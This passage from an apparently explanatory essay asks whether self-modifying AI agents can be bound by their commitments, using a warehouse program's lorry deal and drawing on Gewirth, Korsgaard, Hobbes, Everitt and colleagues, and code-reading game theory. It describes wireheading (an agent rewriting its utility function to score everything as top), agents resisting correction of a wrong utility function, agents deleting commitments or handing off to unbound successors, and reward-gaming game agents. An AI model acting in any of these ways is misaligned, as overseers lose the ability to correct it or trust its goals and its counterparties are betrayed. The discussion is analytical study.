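The two programs behave identically with rivals who look later. Their lorries leave at the same time on Friday, although this is rational under one theory and the irrational result of a rational edit under the other, as Parfit said of his behaviour after taking the drug. The difference could matter on Friday, when a program that still judges each edit case by case should delete its new rule, just as Gauthier's constrained maximiser should if Parfit is right. To avoid this, the program would also have needed to replace the way it judges edits. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent using their theory has no such temptation, because it expects a procedure that switched at the last moment to lose more than it gained. As far as they know, this holds whenever an agent's results depend on what it does rather than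 on which theory it uses.

Defenders of functional decision theory object that causal decision theory, by its own standard, requires agents to abandon it as soon as possible. Some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that an agent can rationally want to prevent itself from doing what will later be rational. But the program sends its lorry for the same reason whether it followed functional decision theory from the start or edited itself on Sunday: agents that do so get more. In neither case does it have any reason to help a rival that can't predict its actions and has nothing to offer in return.

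## The view that morality binds every agent, whatever its code

Philosophers in Kant's tradition think it is a mistake to start from what the program could gain, as nearly all the views so far do. They argue that the program must respect its rival's interests simply because both are agents. Moral realists reach a similar conclusion from moral truths that hold whatever anybody wants. On either view, the agreement settles which day the lorry is due but is not the source of the duty to send it.

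### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth tries to show that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle, even if they care nothing for morality. Each agent has to take the steps for itself, so they are in the first person:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve my purposes, whatever they are, so I must regard both as necessary goods.
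4. I must therefore have freedom and well-being.
5. Other agents should not interfere with my having them.
6. I therefore have a right to them.
7. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
8. All agents with purposes therefore have the same right.

Gewirth concludes that every agent should respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

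The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that "good" in step 2 means only worth achieving by whatever standard the agent uses, so a burglar regards a burglary as good. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being covers what an agent needs to succeed, from life and food to protection against theft and broken promises. The rival therefore has a claim against broken promises before it makes any agreement. That claim would supply the earlier duty to keep promises that Princeton's honor code had to assume.

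Gewirth defends step 6 by arguing that an agent can't deny having this right. Denying it would mean accepting that others may take away its freedom and well-being, which the agent can't accept because it needs both for everything it does. At this stage the right is only prudential, meaning that the agent claims it to protect its own interests. It becomes a moral right at step 8, when the agent has to grant it to everyone.

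Step 7 prevents the agent from claiming the right only for itself. Course notes from Pomona College (2019) give the example of someone who claims the right only because he is American or male. He would have to admit that he would lack the right without that feature, yet even without it he would still be an agent and would still have to claim the right.

Critics chiefly reject the move from step 4 to step 6. Suppose the warehouse program needs electricity for everything it does and thinks that its rival "should not" cut the power. "Should not" might mean only that a power cut would frustrate the program's purposes. Step 5 then follows, but the program can admit that its rival makes the same demand and still cut the rival's power without contradicting itself. "Should not" might instead mean that the rival has a reason to leave the power on. Step 8 would then have moral force, but the program's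 need doesn't show that the rival has such a reason. Gewirth needs the second meaning but seems to have an argument only for the first.

Another set of Pomona College notes discusses whether someone who will die without a heart transplant is logically committed to thinking that she has a right to one. She needs a heart for every purpose she has, but it is much less clear that she would contradict herself by saying that she needs one and has no right to it.

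Gewirth doesn't claim to derive rights from facts about what agents need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proves at most that every rational agent must hold that all agents have these rights. He replies that what an agent must rationally accept is also what it ought to do, so this is as good a reason as anyone could have. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't fix step 5.

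Self-modification creates a smaller problem at step 3. People will almost inevitably have new purposes tomorrow, so they need freedom and well-being in general. A program could edit itself to have only one purpose, such as delivering a parcel tonight and then shutting down for good. It would need electricity until the parcel arrived, but it is hard to see why it would have to claim anything after that.

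### Kornai's limit on artificial agents

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) uses Gewirth's argument to set a limit on what AGIs would do. He wants only to stop them from wiping out humanity, not to give them a complete ethics. He estimates that this requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he thinks no physical lock could be reliable enough and only a mathematical proof would suffice.

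Kornai wants Gewirth's principle to bind AGIs as mathematical theorems do, whatever their utility functions. His examples are the impossibility of squaring the circle and the first Sylow theorem, a result about the algebraic structures called finite groups. No AGI can build a finite group that violates that theorem.

But Sylow's theorem limits what can exist, whereas a proof of Gewirth's principle would limit only what an agent can consistently believe. An agent can still break the principle and contradict itself, as people often do. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild", and he cites Robert Nozick's remark that someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can happily go on believing what he did before.

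Kornai hopes that competition would limit AGIs that reject Gewirth's principle. He would like to prove that any system of logic that outperforms its alternatives must also yield the principle. AGIs that rejected it would then be worse at reasoning, and stronger AGIs that accepted it could restrain them. He has no proof, and he calls his remarks on the subject speculative.

Kornai also assumes that the agents are at least as autonomous and rational as humans, and that they recognise humans as agents with purposes. He worries about the second assumption because people have often denied others their rights by declaring them subhuman, and an AGI might do the same to us. He adds that a loose coalition of AGIs might deny that there is any single "I" to take the first step of the argument.

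Another assumption, that intentions are stable, matters even more for agents that can rewrite themselves. A formal version of the argument needs it because, as Kornai notes, an agent doesn't count as intending to do something later if it is free to change its mind in the meantime. Much of the dispute is about whether agents that can rewrite themselves can have stable intentions.

Logicians have since done part of what he asked for. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes a version of Gewirth's theory in formal logic and reports that theorem-proving programs revealed hidden issues in the argument. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) calls these issues minor and says the programs also helped fix them. The steps of the computer proof correspond to Gewirth's own.

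This makes a slip in the logic less likely. However, a theorem prover doesn't check whether its premises are true, so a critic can still reject whichever premise turns the agent's need into a claim on others. The length of Gewirth's argument raises another doubt, because Kornai himself recommends relying on short, simple proofs. The full argument runs to 380 pages and a later summary to 60.

### Korsgaard and the shmagent

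In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard starts from what it is to act, not from what agents need. An agent often has several desires at once. If the strongest one simply won, something would happen inside the agent, but the agent wouldn't have done it. Korsgaard argues that to act, an agent must step back from its desires and choose a principle that determines which of them give it reasons to act. Choosing the principle makes it a single agent instead of a collection of impulses, so it constitutes itself by acting.

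She adds that genuine reasons are public, so the principle must be one that every rational agent could share. This leads her to Kant's categorical imperative, which requires agents to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Suppose the warehouse program adopts the principle of keeping its agreements unless breaking them pays more. If every firm followed that principle, nobody would lend a lorry, so the program couldn't will it for everyone. Korsgaard would therefore consider its breach a defective action. The program would still be an agent, because actions can meet her standard to different degrees.

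A unified agent probably does not need a principle that others could share. A program that always does whatever is most profitable for its own firm seems unified enough. Other constitutivists, philosophers who derive norms from the nature of agency, arrive at much less demanding ones. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* gives the example of James Dreier, who requires only that agents be disposed to take the means to their ends. A program that efficiently cheats its rival meets this requirement.

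In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) argues that this approach fails even if Korsgaard is right about what agency requires. The rules of chess determine how a bishop moves but give nobody a reason to play, and he thinks the requirements of agency likewise give nobody a reason to be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which closely resembles an agent but lacks the aims that constitutivists build into agency. When Korsgaard tells it that it can't act without constituting itself, it replies that it doesn't care about acting and is happy to "shmact". To answer it, she would need a reason to be an agent, and that reason couldn't come from the nature of agency.

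A common reply is that nobody can ask for this reason from outside agency. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that a chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth the time. Someone who asks whether to be an agent, by contrast, is still asking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. A shmagent that really takes part in the argument is therefore an agent.

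This shows that the shmagent can't coherently state its challenge, but not that there is reason to follow the standards of agency. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* illustrates Enoch's worry with a made-up game in which players steal food from children. Even if a player could not stop playing, the rules would give him no reason to steal.

The same paper suggests that constitutivists could instead deny that their view requires a reason to be an agent. A hundred objects can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, without a further red object to explain why. Likewise, the nature of agency could give agents reasons without a prior reason to be an agent. Constitutivists would still have to explain how, and the paper only sketches an answer.

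### Rewriting oneself out of agency

For humans, the shmagent is mostly imaginary. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or dying, but then they can't run a business. A program might delete whatever makes it weigh reasons but keep the parts that negotiate, plan routes and send out lorries. It would then go on doing business while being indifferent to the standards of agency.

Ferrero's reply still applies to the decision to make this edit. An agent that deliberately gives up its agency has to consider whether it has good enough reason to and choose means that work, so it exercises its agency in giving it up. If agency brings moral duties, the program has them on Sunday when it decides, and they may forbid the edit. Kornai similarly says that an agent can't escape responsibility by creating an instrument to do its dirty work. A program that turned itself into such an instrument to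 avoid sending a lorry on Friday would be responsible for the result, much as a driver who gets drunk before driving home is responsible for the crash.

So the ability to leave agency doesn't strengthen Enoch's argument in the case of an agent that is still deciding, but it makes the argument matter more in practice. Under a theory that derives duties from agency, the program has no duties once the edit is complete, so it does nothing wrong by keeping its lorry. It did wrong earlier, when it decided to make the edit. Sometimes there is no such decision, because a virus could make the same change, or a developer could build a shmagent from the start, in which case the developer would be responsible.

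Self-modification also weakens one way of deriving morality from agency. Critics object that the ability to respond to reasons is not enough to support moral norms. Some constitutivists therefore add features of human agency, such as the drives people share or their dependence on living with others. No human can give these up, so norms based on them are as inescapable for us as norms based on agency itself. A program could remove such features from itself and remain an agent. The more features constitutivists add, the more morality they can derive, but the easier it becomes for an agent with editable code to opt out.

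### Duties that no argument would enforce

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, so they don't need to derive morality from the nature of agency. If it is true in this way that the program ought to return the favour, it will still have that duty after deleting its concern for honesty, just as the depot would stay where it is if the program deleted its map. The duty can hold even for an agent that no argument would persuade.

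A rival waiting for a lorry would also want assurance that the program will act on this truth. Olle Häggström, who co-wrote the earlier argument about AGIs that rewrite their goals, has identified three claims that together would guarantee this for a superintelligence, an AI vastly more capable than any human. The claims are that there are moral truths, that agents can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call the third claim moral internalism. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and so would want to do it.

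These claims have respectable support. In a 2020 survey, 65% of philosophers who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured its denial. But Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers probably hold both views than the separate figures suggest. Many internalists also hold that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

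Dung's main objection is that even the strongest internalism only restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Strong internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They only deny that she means "I ought to" in the full sense when she says it. Likewise, internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. It only implies that the superintelligence wasn't making a sincere moral judgment.

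### Intelligence and what an agent wants

Sceptics who follow David Hume go further and deny that this superintelligence has any reason to spare us. They hold that reasoning can show an agent what is true and how to get what it wants, but that an agent has a reason to act only if the act would serve something it wants. Morality may then apply to an agent that cares only about paperclips, as etiquette applies to Foot's rude guest, without giving it a reason to comply.

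Realists reply that some preferences are mistaken in themselves. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Most people would say he is making a mistake, but he isn't if reasons depend only on what he wants and he still wants this after clear reflection. The case is less far-fetched for an agent that can edit its preferences one line at a time. But even if everyone has a reason to avoid their own agony, we need another argument to show that they have a reason to prevent someone else's.

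Humeans can easily explain why intelligence doesn't guarantee morality. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. An AGI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning, so it could be intelligent without having a sensible goal.

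Some critics doubt that intelligence and goals are so independent. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider its goals, since humans can, and would then see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. Peter Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. If he is right, developers may struggle to build a highly intelligent system that lacks moral understanding.

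Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. The AGI might write the best ethics papers, but goal preservation would usually keep it making paperclips. Kornai claims that an error-free version of Gewirth's argument would override Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for any AGI able to follow it. Dung's distinction creates a problem for this claim, because an AGI could check every line of the proof without being motivated to act on it.

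People do sometimes revise even their deepest aims after reflection, but Dung suggests that a human's final goals may be more like the drives to breathe and eat, which nobody reasons themselves out of. He also points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results more than others. Developers can use almost any reward, including a meaningless one. Some programs that play video games have learned to collect points by going in circles instead of playing as intended. This is evidence that, at least in narrow tasks, a system can become skilled at pursuing a goal that isn't worthwhile. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with such a wide range of rewards.

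### Which sense of "binding" each argument supports

The table shows what would follow for the warehouse program if each argument succeeded.

| Argument | Will it keep the agreement? | Is the norm inescapable? | Does it have a reason to comply? | Does it owe this to the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gewirth | Not necessarily | Yes, while it is an agent | Yes | Yes, because the rival has rights |
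| Kornai | Yes, if it acts on what it can prove and recognises the rival as an agent | Yes, while it is an agent | Yes | Yes, because the rival has rights |
| Korsgaard | Not necessarily | Yes, while it is an agent | Yes | Only with a further argument |
| Moral realism | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, if moral truths give reasons | Yes, if such debts are among the moral truths |
| Humean scepticism | Only if it wants to | Only as etiquette is | Only if it serves what the program wants | Only by the rules of a practice |

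Korsgaard's entry in the last column is weaker than Gewirth's because an agent that breaks a principle everyone can share may not wrong anyone in particular. The program might have failed as an agent, but its rival would need to show why that failure gives the rival grounds to complain.

Under Gewirth's theory, or a realism that includes duties to keep promises, the program should return the favour even to a rival that predicts nothing and has nothing more to offer. No earlier view gave a purely self-interested program a reason to do that. But the rival has to decide on Monday whether to send its lorry, and it can know that the program will have a duty to send one back without knowing whether the program will do so.

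## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself can bind itself

Hobbes thought that no rule binds a person who has the power to repeal it. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he applies this to the sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws. A sovereign can repeal any law he dislikes, so Hobbes concludes that the law never bound him. For the same reason, he thinks nobody can have an obligation to himself alone: "he that can bind, can release".

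A program with full control over its code is in the sovereign's position. It can write an instruction on Sunday to send its lorry on Friday, then delete the instruction when Friday comes. Hobbes also holds that an old law gets its authority from the present sovereign, who lets it stand, rather than from whoever made it. By the same reasoning, Sunday's instruction has force on Friday only because the program hasn't deleted it.

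This could mean that the program has no obligation to send its lorry, or that it probably won't. Hobbes was writing about obligation, and philosophers have examined his reasoning most closely in a debate about whether people can owe anything to themselves.

### The paradox of self-release

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody has duties to themselves. Muñoz (2020), in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out the three claims behind the argument:

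1. If A has a duty to B, B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

Suppose a woman owes it to herself to stop smoking. By the first two claims, she has a right against herself that she can give up, which would release her from the duty. But by the third, she cannot release herself. So either she owes herself nothing or one of the three claims is false. The same applies to a program that has resolved to send its lorry but has promised nobody that it will.

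Many defenders of duties to oneself say that people can't waive them. Paul Schofield, for example, thinks that people can have duties to their past and future selves, who aren't there to release them. If so, Friday's program might owe the lorry to Sunday's program, which no longer exists to release it. Muñoz objects that this makes duties to oneself far too strict. On Schofield's view, a patient couldn't agree to have her wisdom teeth out, because she can't yet consent on behalf of the groggy person she will be in the dentist's chair.

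Other philosophers reject the third claim. Tim Oakley argues that people sometimes do release themselves, at least from slight duties that concern their own lives. An example might be a promise to a friend not to smoke this week, which is about the smoker's own body but is owed to the friend. Muñoz thinks this leaves Singer's problem unsolved, because the problem is about duties people owe to themselves.

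Muñoz takes his own answer from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who replied to Hobbes that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it. Likewise, a student who can drop a class at any time still has to attend until she signs the form. Muñoz adds that being allowed to make an act permissible doesn't make it permissible already. He may ask his neighbour Carol for her bike and ride it to work if she agrees, but it doesn't follow that he may take it without asking.

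But a duty that lasts only until the agent cancels it may not constrain the agent much. If the sovereign wants free sandwiches, he can pass a law that sovereigns eat free, so the law against theft never makes him go without them. Muñoz accepts that a duty of this kind gives no reason to comply, only a reason not to break it without cancelling it first. If a program owed it only to itself to send the lorry, it would then have a reason to delete its resolution before keeping the lorry, but no reason to send the lorry.

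Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks this concedes too much. In his example, a painter destroys his masterpiece because his brother mocked it, then blames himself. The blame makes sense only if he had a strong enough reason not to destroy the painting, so destroying it can't also have released him. Schaab argues that self-release is difficult, and cites Yuliya Kanygina's view that it requires considered approval. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado hasn't released himself from the duty not to harm himself, but a scientist who does so after carefully weighing the risk has. Schofield compares someone who can waive her own duties to a prisoner who holds the key to her handcuffs. Schaab replies that the handcuffs still restrain her until she uses the key, and that releasing oneself from a duty is rarely that easy.

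Requiring considered approval for release prevents a program from releasing itself by hastily deleting a line of code. But a program that can edit its own standards could soon bring itself to approve. A rival would be unwise to lend it a lorry by relying on a duty that ends whenever the program sincerely changes its mind.

### Duties to the rival

Hobbes's conclusion covers only a person who "is bound to himself only", but the lorry agreement is a promise to somebody else. The promise gives the rival a right, and with that right the power to release the program from its duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, a friend who has paid for your coffee can end your debt by saying "My treat", but you can't. If the program deletes its instruction, it may lose its motive to send the lorry, but it still has a duty to send it. Oakley's exception doesn't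 apply, because the lorry matters a good deal to the rival's business.

To be free on Friday, a program therefore has to ask its rival to release it. Muñoz imagines he has promised someone a lift from the airport and knows they would happily find another way home. He thinks this duty gives him no reason to make the trip, since he could phone and get out of it. Schaab replies that the duty ends only if Muñoz does phone, so until then he has a reason to go. On both views, he wrongs the other person if he doesn't turn up without phoning, and the program wrongs its rival if it keeps its lorry without asking.

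Consent normally releases someone from a promise only if it is informed, voluntary and competent, so the program couldn't escape by editing the rival's code to make it consent. Muñoz reports cases from the philosopher Daniel Kading in which the promisee can't release the promisor because the promisee has died, has promised not to, or has transferred the power to a third party. If the rival's firm closed on Wednesday, the program might have a duty that nobody could cancel.

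Whether the program actually sends the lorry, though, depends on what it wants on Friday.

### Whether the agent would want to undo the change

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that can make any change to their policy or utility function at any time. At each step, such an agent picks the action with the highest value. An action's value is the score the agent expects at that step plus γ times the value of everything that follows, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The paper compares three ways of calculating this value, which lead to very different behaviour.

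A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to give itself a utility function that always returns 1, the top score. Its expected total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible, where γ is the discount factor. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its own utility function. The new function gives every position the top score, so the program no longer has to win.

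An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. It may therefore modify itself by accident and damage itself.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts what its changed self would do. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, because a successor that gave every outcome the top score would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will be too. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

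Suppose the warehouse program changed its preferences on Sunday so that withholding its lorry from a rival that has sent one lowers its utility by 2. The rival has since sent its lorry. On Friday the program can either keep the new preference and send its own lorry, or delete the preference and withhold its lorry.

| How the program values the future | Keep the preference and send | Delete it and withhold | Result |
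|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 2 | 3, by the preferences it will then have | It deletes the preference |
| Ignorant | 2 | 2, because it expects to send anyway | It may do either |
| Realistic | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1, by its present preferences | It keeps the preference |

The realistic program could delete its preference on any day, but it never wants to. Hobbes's principle that "he is free, that can be free when he will" concerns only what an agent could do. To predict what the program will do on Friday, the rival also needs to know what it would choose.

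This protection covers the program's goals but not its other rules, so it helps MacIntosh's agents but not Gauthier's, whose only goal is still profit. Breaking the agreement must also carry a penalty in itself, because the program could delete a feeling of guilt.

The theorem also assumes that an agent's edits don't affect what it observes, which excludes cases where others read the agent's code and react. The program changed its preferences on Sunday because the rival would notice, so the theorem doesn't rule out that edit. For the same reason, it doesn't rule out a later edit that another firm would reward.

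Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, doubt that rational agents have to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. If they are right, the program could drop its concern for the agreement without being irrational. But a realistic agent treats changing its goals as an action, and takes that action only if it has the highest value by the agent's present goals. A developer could build such an agent even if rationality doesn't require agents to work this way.

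Southan and colleagues also allow that an agent might have a reason not to adopt goals that would lead to an outcome it believes is wrong. A program that believed it owed the rival a lorry might therefore have a further reason to keep its present preferences.

### How the commitment could still fail

A realistic agent has to predict what its edits will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that it can, and say that later work should relax this assumption. They also count accidental changes as self-modification, such as when a Mars rover damages its computer by driving into a rock. Even a small risk of error adds up. If each update has a 1% chance of accidentally deleting the agent's concern for the agreement, that concern has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates.

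Errors can also be too small to notice. Suppose each update weakens the penalty for a breach by 5%. The penalty starts at 2 and falls below 1 at the fourteenth update, after which the gain from breaking the agreement exceeds the penalty. The program would have refused a single edit that halved the penalty, but it now judges new edits by its weakened preference, so goal preservation protects the damaged version. The program could reduce this risk by comparing each new version with Sunday's original instead of with the latest one.

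The theorem doesn't cover changes that someone else makes, so a developer or an intruder could remove the preference against the program's will. A third firm could also threaten to do damage worth 5 unless the program deletes its preference and withholds the lorry. Refusing would leave the program with 2 − 5 = −3, while giving in would leave it with 1 by its present preferences, so a realistic program would give in. An instruction hidden earlier, such as the virus that Miller and colleagues describe, could restore the program's old preferences without the program deciding anything on Friday.

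The program might also build a successor. If it cares only about not withholding a lorry itself, it could hand the business to a new program without that concern and shut down before Friday. If it cares whether the rival gets the lorry, it has a reason to give its successor the same concern. A commitment meant to outlast the agent therefore has to cover the result, not just the agent's own conduct.

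### The cost of a commitment nobody can undo

The program could prevent some of these failures by making the preference permanent, perhaps by giving up its power to edit that part of its code. This is risky if circumstances change. Suppose a flood on Thursday means the program's firm urgently needs its own lorry, so sending it on Friday would cost an extra 20. If the chance of such an emergency is *e*, a permanent commitment is worth 2 − 20*e* on average, compared with 1 for making no agreement, so it is worth making only if *e* is below 5%. The chance may be that low for a single week, but it will usually be higher for a commitment that lasts for decades.

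The agent may also have committed itself to the wrong thing. Hobbes says in *Of Civil Laws* that a judge who decides a case wrongly isn't obliged to persist in the error, and must rule differently in similar cases. An agent with a permanent commitment couldn't do this. Even without one, a realistic agent may resist correction, for the same reason that it is reliable towards the rival. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent's designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will oppose attempts to change it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

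The parties could write exceptions into the commitment, such as one for floods. But if the program decides when an exception applies, it will be tempted to declare a flood whenever it needs its lorry. It would be better to let only the rival release the program, as with an ordinary promise. The program then can't free itself, but the two can still respond together to events that neither foresaw. But in an emergency, release is worth almost 20 to the program, so the rival could charge nearly that much for it. They could avoid this by giving the power of release to a neutral third party, as in one of Kading's cases.

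### Constitutions and parliaments

Countries face a similar choice when they write constitutions. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) traces a debate about whether a people binds itself by adopting a constitution. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Elster suggested that voters use features such as regular elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. His model was Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly compared a constitution to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk.

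Elster later called his suggestion a mistake. He objected that constitutions may bind other people instead of those who wrote them, and that they may not be able to bind anyone. Rothwell thinks both sides wrongly assume that a real commitment has to be self-imposed. She argues that whether someone is committed is often outside their control.

Elster's worry about binding others could also apply to a single agent whose preferences change. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who arranges to stop his older self from funding conservative causes. The older man might fairly complain that a stranger had made the arrangement. A program whose preferences had changed since Sunday could make the same complaint, but the complaint would be weak if the program had changed its own preferences to avoid sending the lorry.

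Hobbes's problem applies more directly to a parliament that wants to bind its successors. On his theory, a later parliament with full sovereign power can repeal any law, because old laws continue only by its authority. A parliament might respond with entrenchment, a rule that makes a law harder to repeal, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority. But if an ordinary majority can repeal the two-thirds rule, it can still repeal the law in two votes instead of one. The program has the same difficulty with an instruction that forbids deletion, because it can delete that instruction first. The two-thirds rule could also cover its own repeal, but a later parliament might ignore it, and would succeed if judges, officials and voters went along.

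Entrenchment can still work because so many people would have to agree to undo it. In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls civil laws "artificial chains" that hold because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult. A program that controls all its own code needs nobody's agreement to change it. Dividing that control among several internal parts wouldn't help if the program could rewrite every part. Any equivalent of judges would therefore have to be outside the program, which is a form of outside enforcement.

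The program may be less likely than a parliament to want to undo its commitments, even though it can do so more easily. Elections replace members of parliament with people who may want different things, whether or not the old members approve. A realistic program, by contrast, chooses its successor's preferences and judges them by its own current ones.

### What would settle the question for a particular agent

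Whether the program owes the rival a lorry depends on what it promised and who can release it from that promise, which nobody could settle by examining its code alone. A developer could partly test how the program will treat its commitment by offering it various edits and seeing which it makes. A realistic program should accept an edit that only speeds up its route planning, but refuse one that deletes its concern for agreements or gives it the top score for everything. A hedonistic program would take the top score. An ignorant program would be indifferent to whether it kept its concern for agreements and might keep it by chance, so the developer would need to repeat the offer many times.

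The developer could then offer the program larger and larger rewards for deleting the preference, to see how much it can resist. Comparing old versions of the program would reveal any drift, and a list of everyone with access to its code would show who else could change it. The developer would also need to check whether the program's concern extends to its successors. The rival would want the same information before it sends its lorry on Monday, but it may have to rely on what the program and its developer choose to show it.

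## Whether agents can verify each other's commitments by reading code

Suppose the program and its rival show each other all their code. The rival can then read the instructions that determine whether the program will send its lorry, rather than infer this from past behaviour. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied this case since the 1980s and found that, under certain assumptions, programs that pursue only their own payoffs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that they play only once.

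### Programs that recognise their own copies

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. The program needs its own text to make the comparison, and it can reproduce that text using a standard programming technique called quining.

If both firms submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the other's code matches its own, both lorries leave, and each firm gets 2. If one firm submits a program with different code, the other firm's CliqueBot withholds its lorry, so the firm that switched gets at most 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of result a program equilibrium, meaning that the programs read each other's code and no owner would gain by submitting a different program.

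An agent that can rewrite itself chooses its code much as these owners do. If the warehouse program and its rival both turn themselves into CliqueBots on Sunday, the program can't get 3 by withholding on Friday. A program that withheld would have different code, so the rival would have withheld from it too. This removes the compliance problem, as long as neither program can change after the other has read it.

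Being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that an equilibrium of the original game remains one when programs can read each other, provided that no player in it chooses at random. Two programs that always withhold are therefore still in equilibrium, because neither can get anything by changing its code if the other never sends. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can support many other outcomes, including unequal ones.

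CliqueBot is also fragile. Critch points out that it will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment, which has no effect on what the code does. It will also defect against the same program written in another language. If two groups of firms adopted slightly different versions, each group would cooperate internally and defect against the other. A firm could give its program a list of acceptable code, but the list would cover only programs that somebody had already examined. Agents that modify themselves would have even more trouble, since a program would lose all its partners after any edit, even one that only made its route planning faster.

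### Programs that look for a proof

A program could ignore the wording of its opponent's code and work out what the code will do, most obviously by running it. But if the opponent uses the same method, the programs simulate each other simulating each other without end, and neither ever acts.

Barasz and colleagues instead study FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms also allow proofs about what programs do and which proofs exist. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will too.

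When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This is not obvious, since each will send its lorry only if it can prove that the other will, and they might seem to wait for each other until both give up. When Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, every one of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

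In Peano Arithmetic, □P means "there is a proof of P", so □P → P means that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then it also proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if a system's axioms prove □P → P, they also prove P. A reliable proof system therefore can't prove □P → P when P is false. This is surprising because □P → P looks harmless. It means only that if P is provable, P is true, and most people would accept that about a famous conjecture.

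The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, which states "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then the axioms prove "if S is provable, then P". They also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together these make P provable, and since □P → P, P is true. So if S is provable, then P. This is what S states, so the argument has proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

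Now let A mean that the first FairBot sends its lorry and B that the second does.

1. The first sends if it finds a proof that the second will, and vice versa, so □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
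5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each FairBot finds this proof, and both lorries leave. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different languages will cooperate, and so will FairBots that use different axioms, as long as the axioms share a suitable core.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose each sends its lorry unless it can prove that the other will withhold. Both will then withhold, even though this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because replacing "sends" with "withholds" in the five steps yields a proof that they will.

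### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always sends its lorry, though it could get 3 by withholding. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. A program that sends its lorry to everyone fails the second test, so PrudentBot withholds from it.

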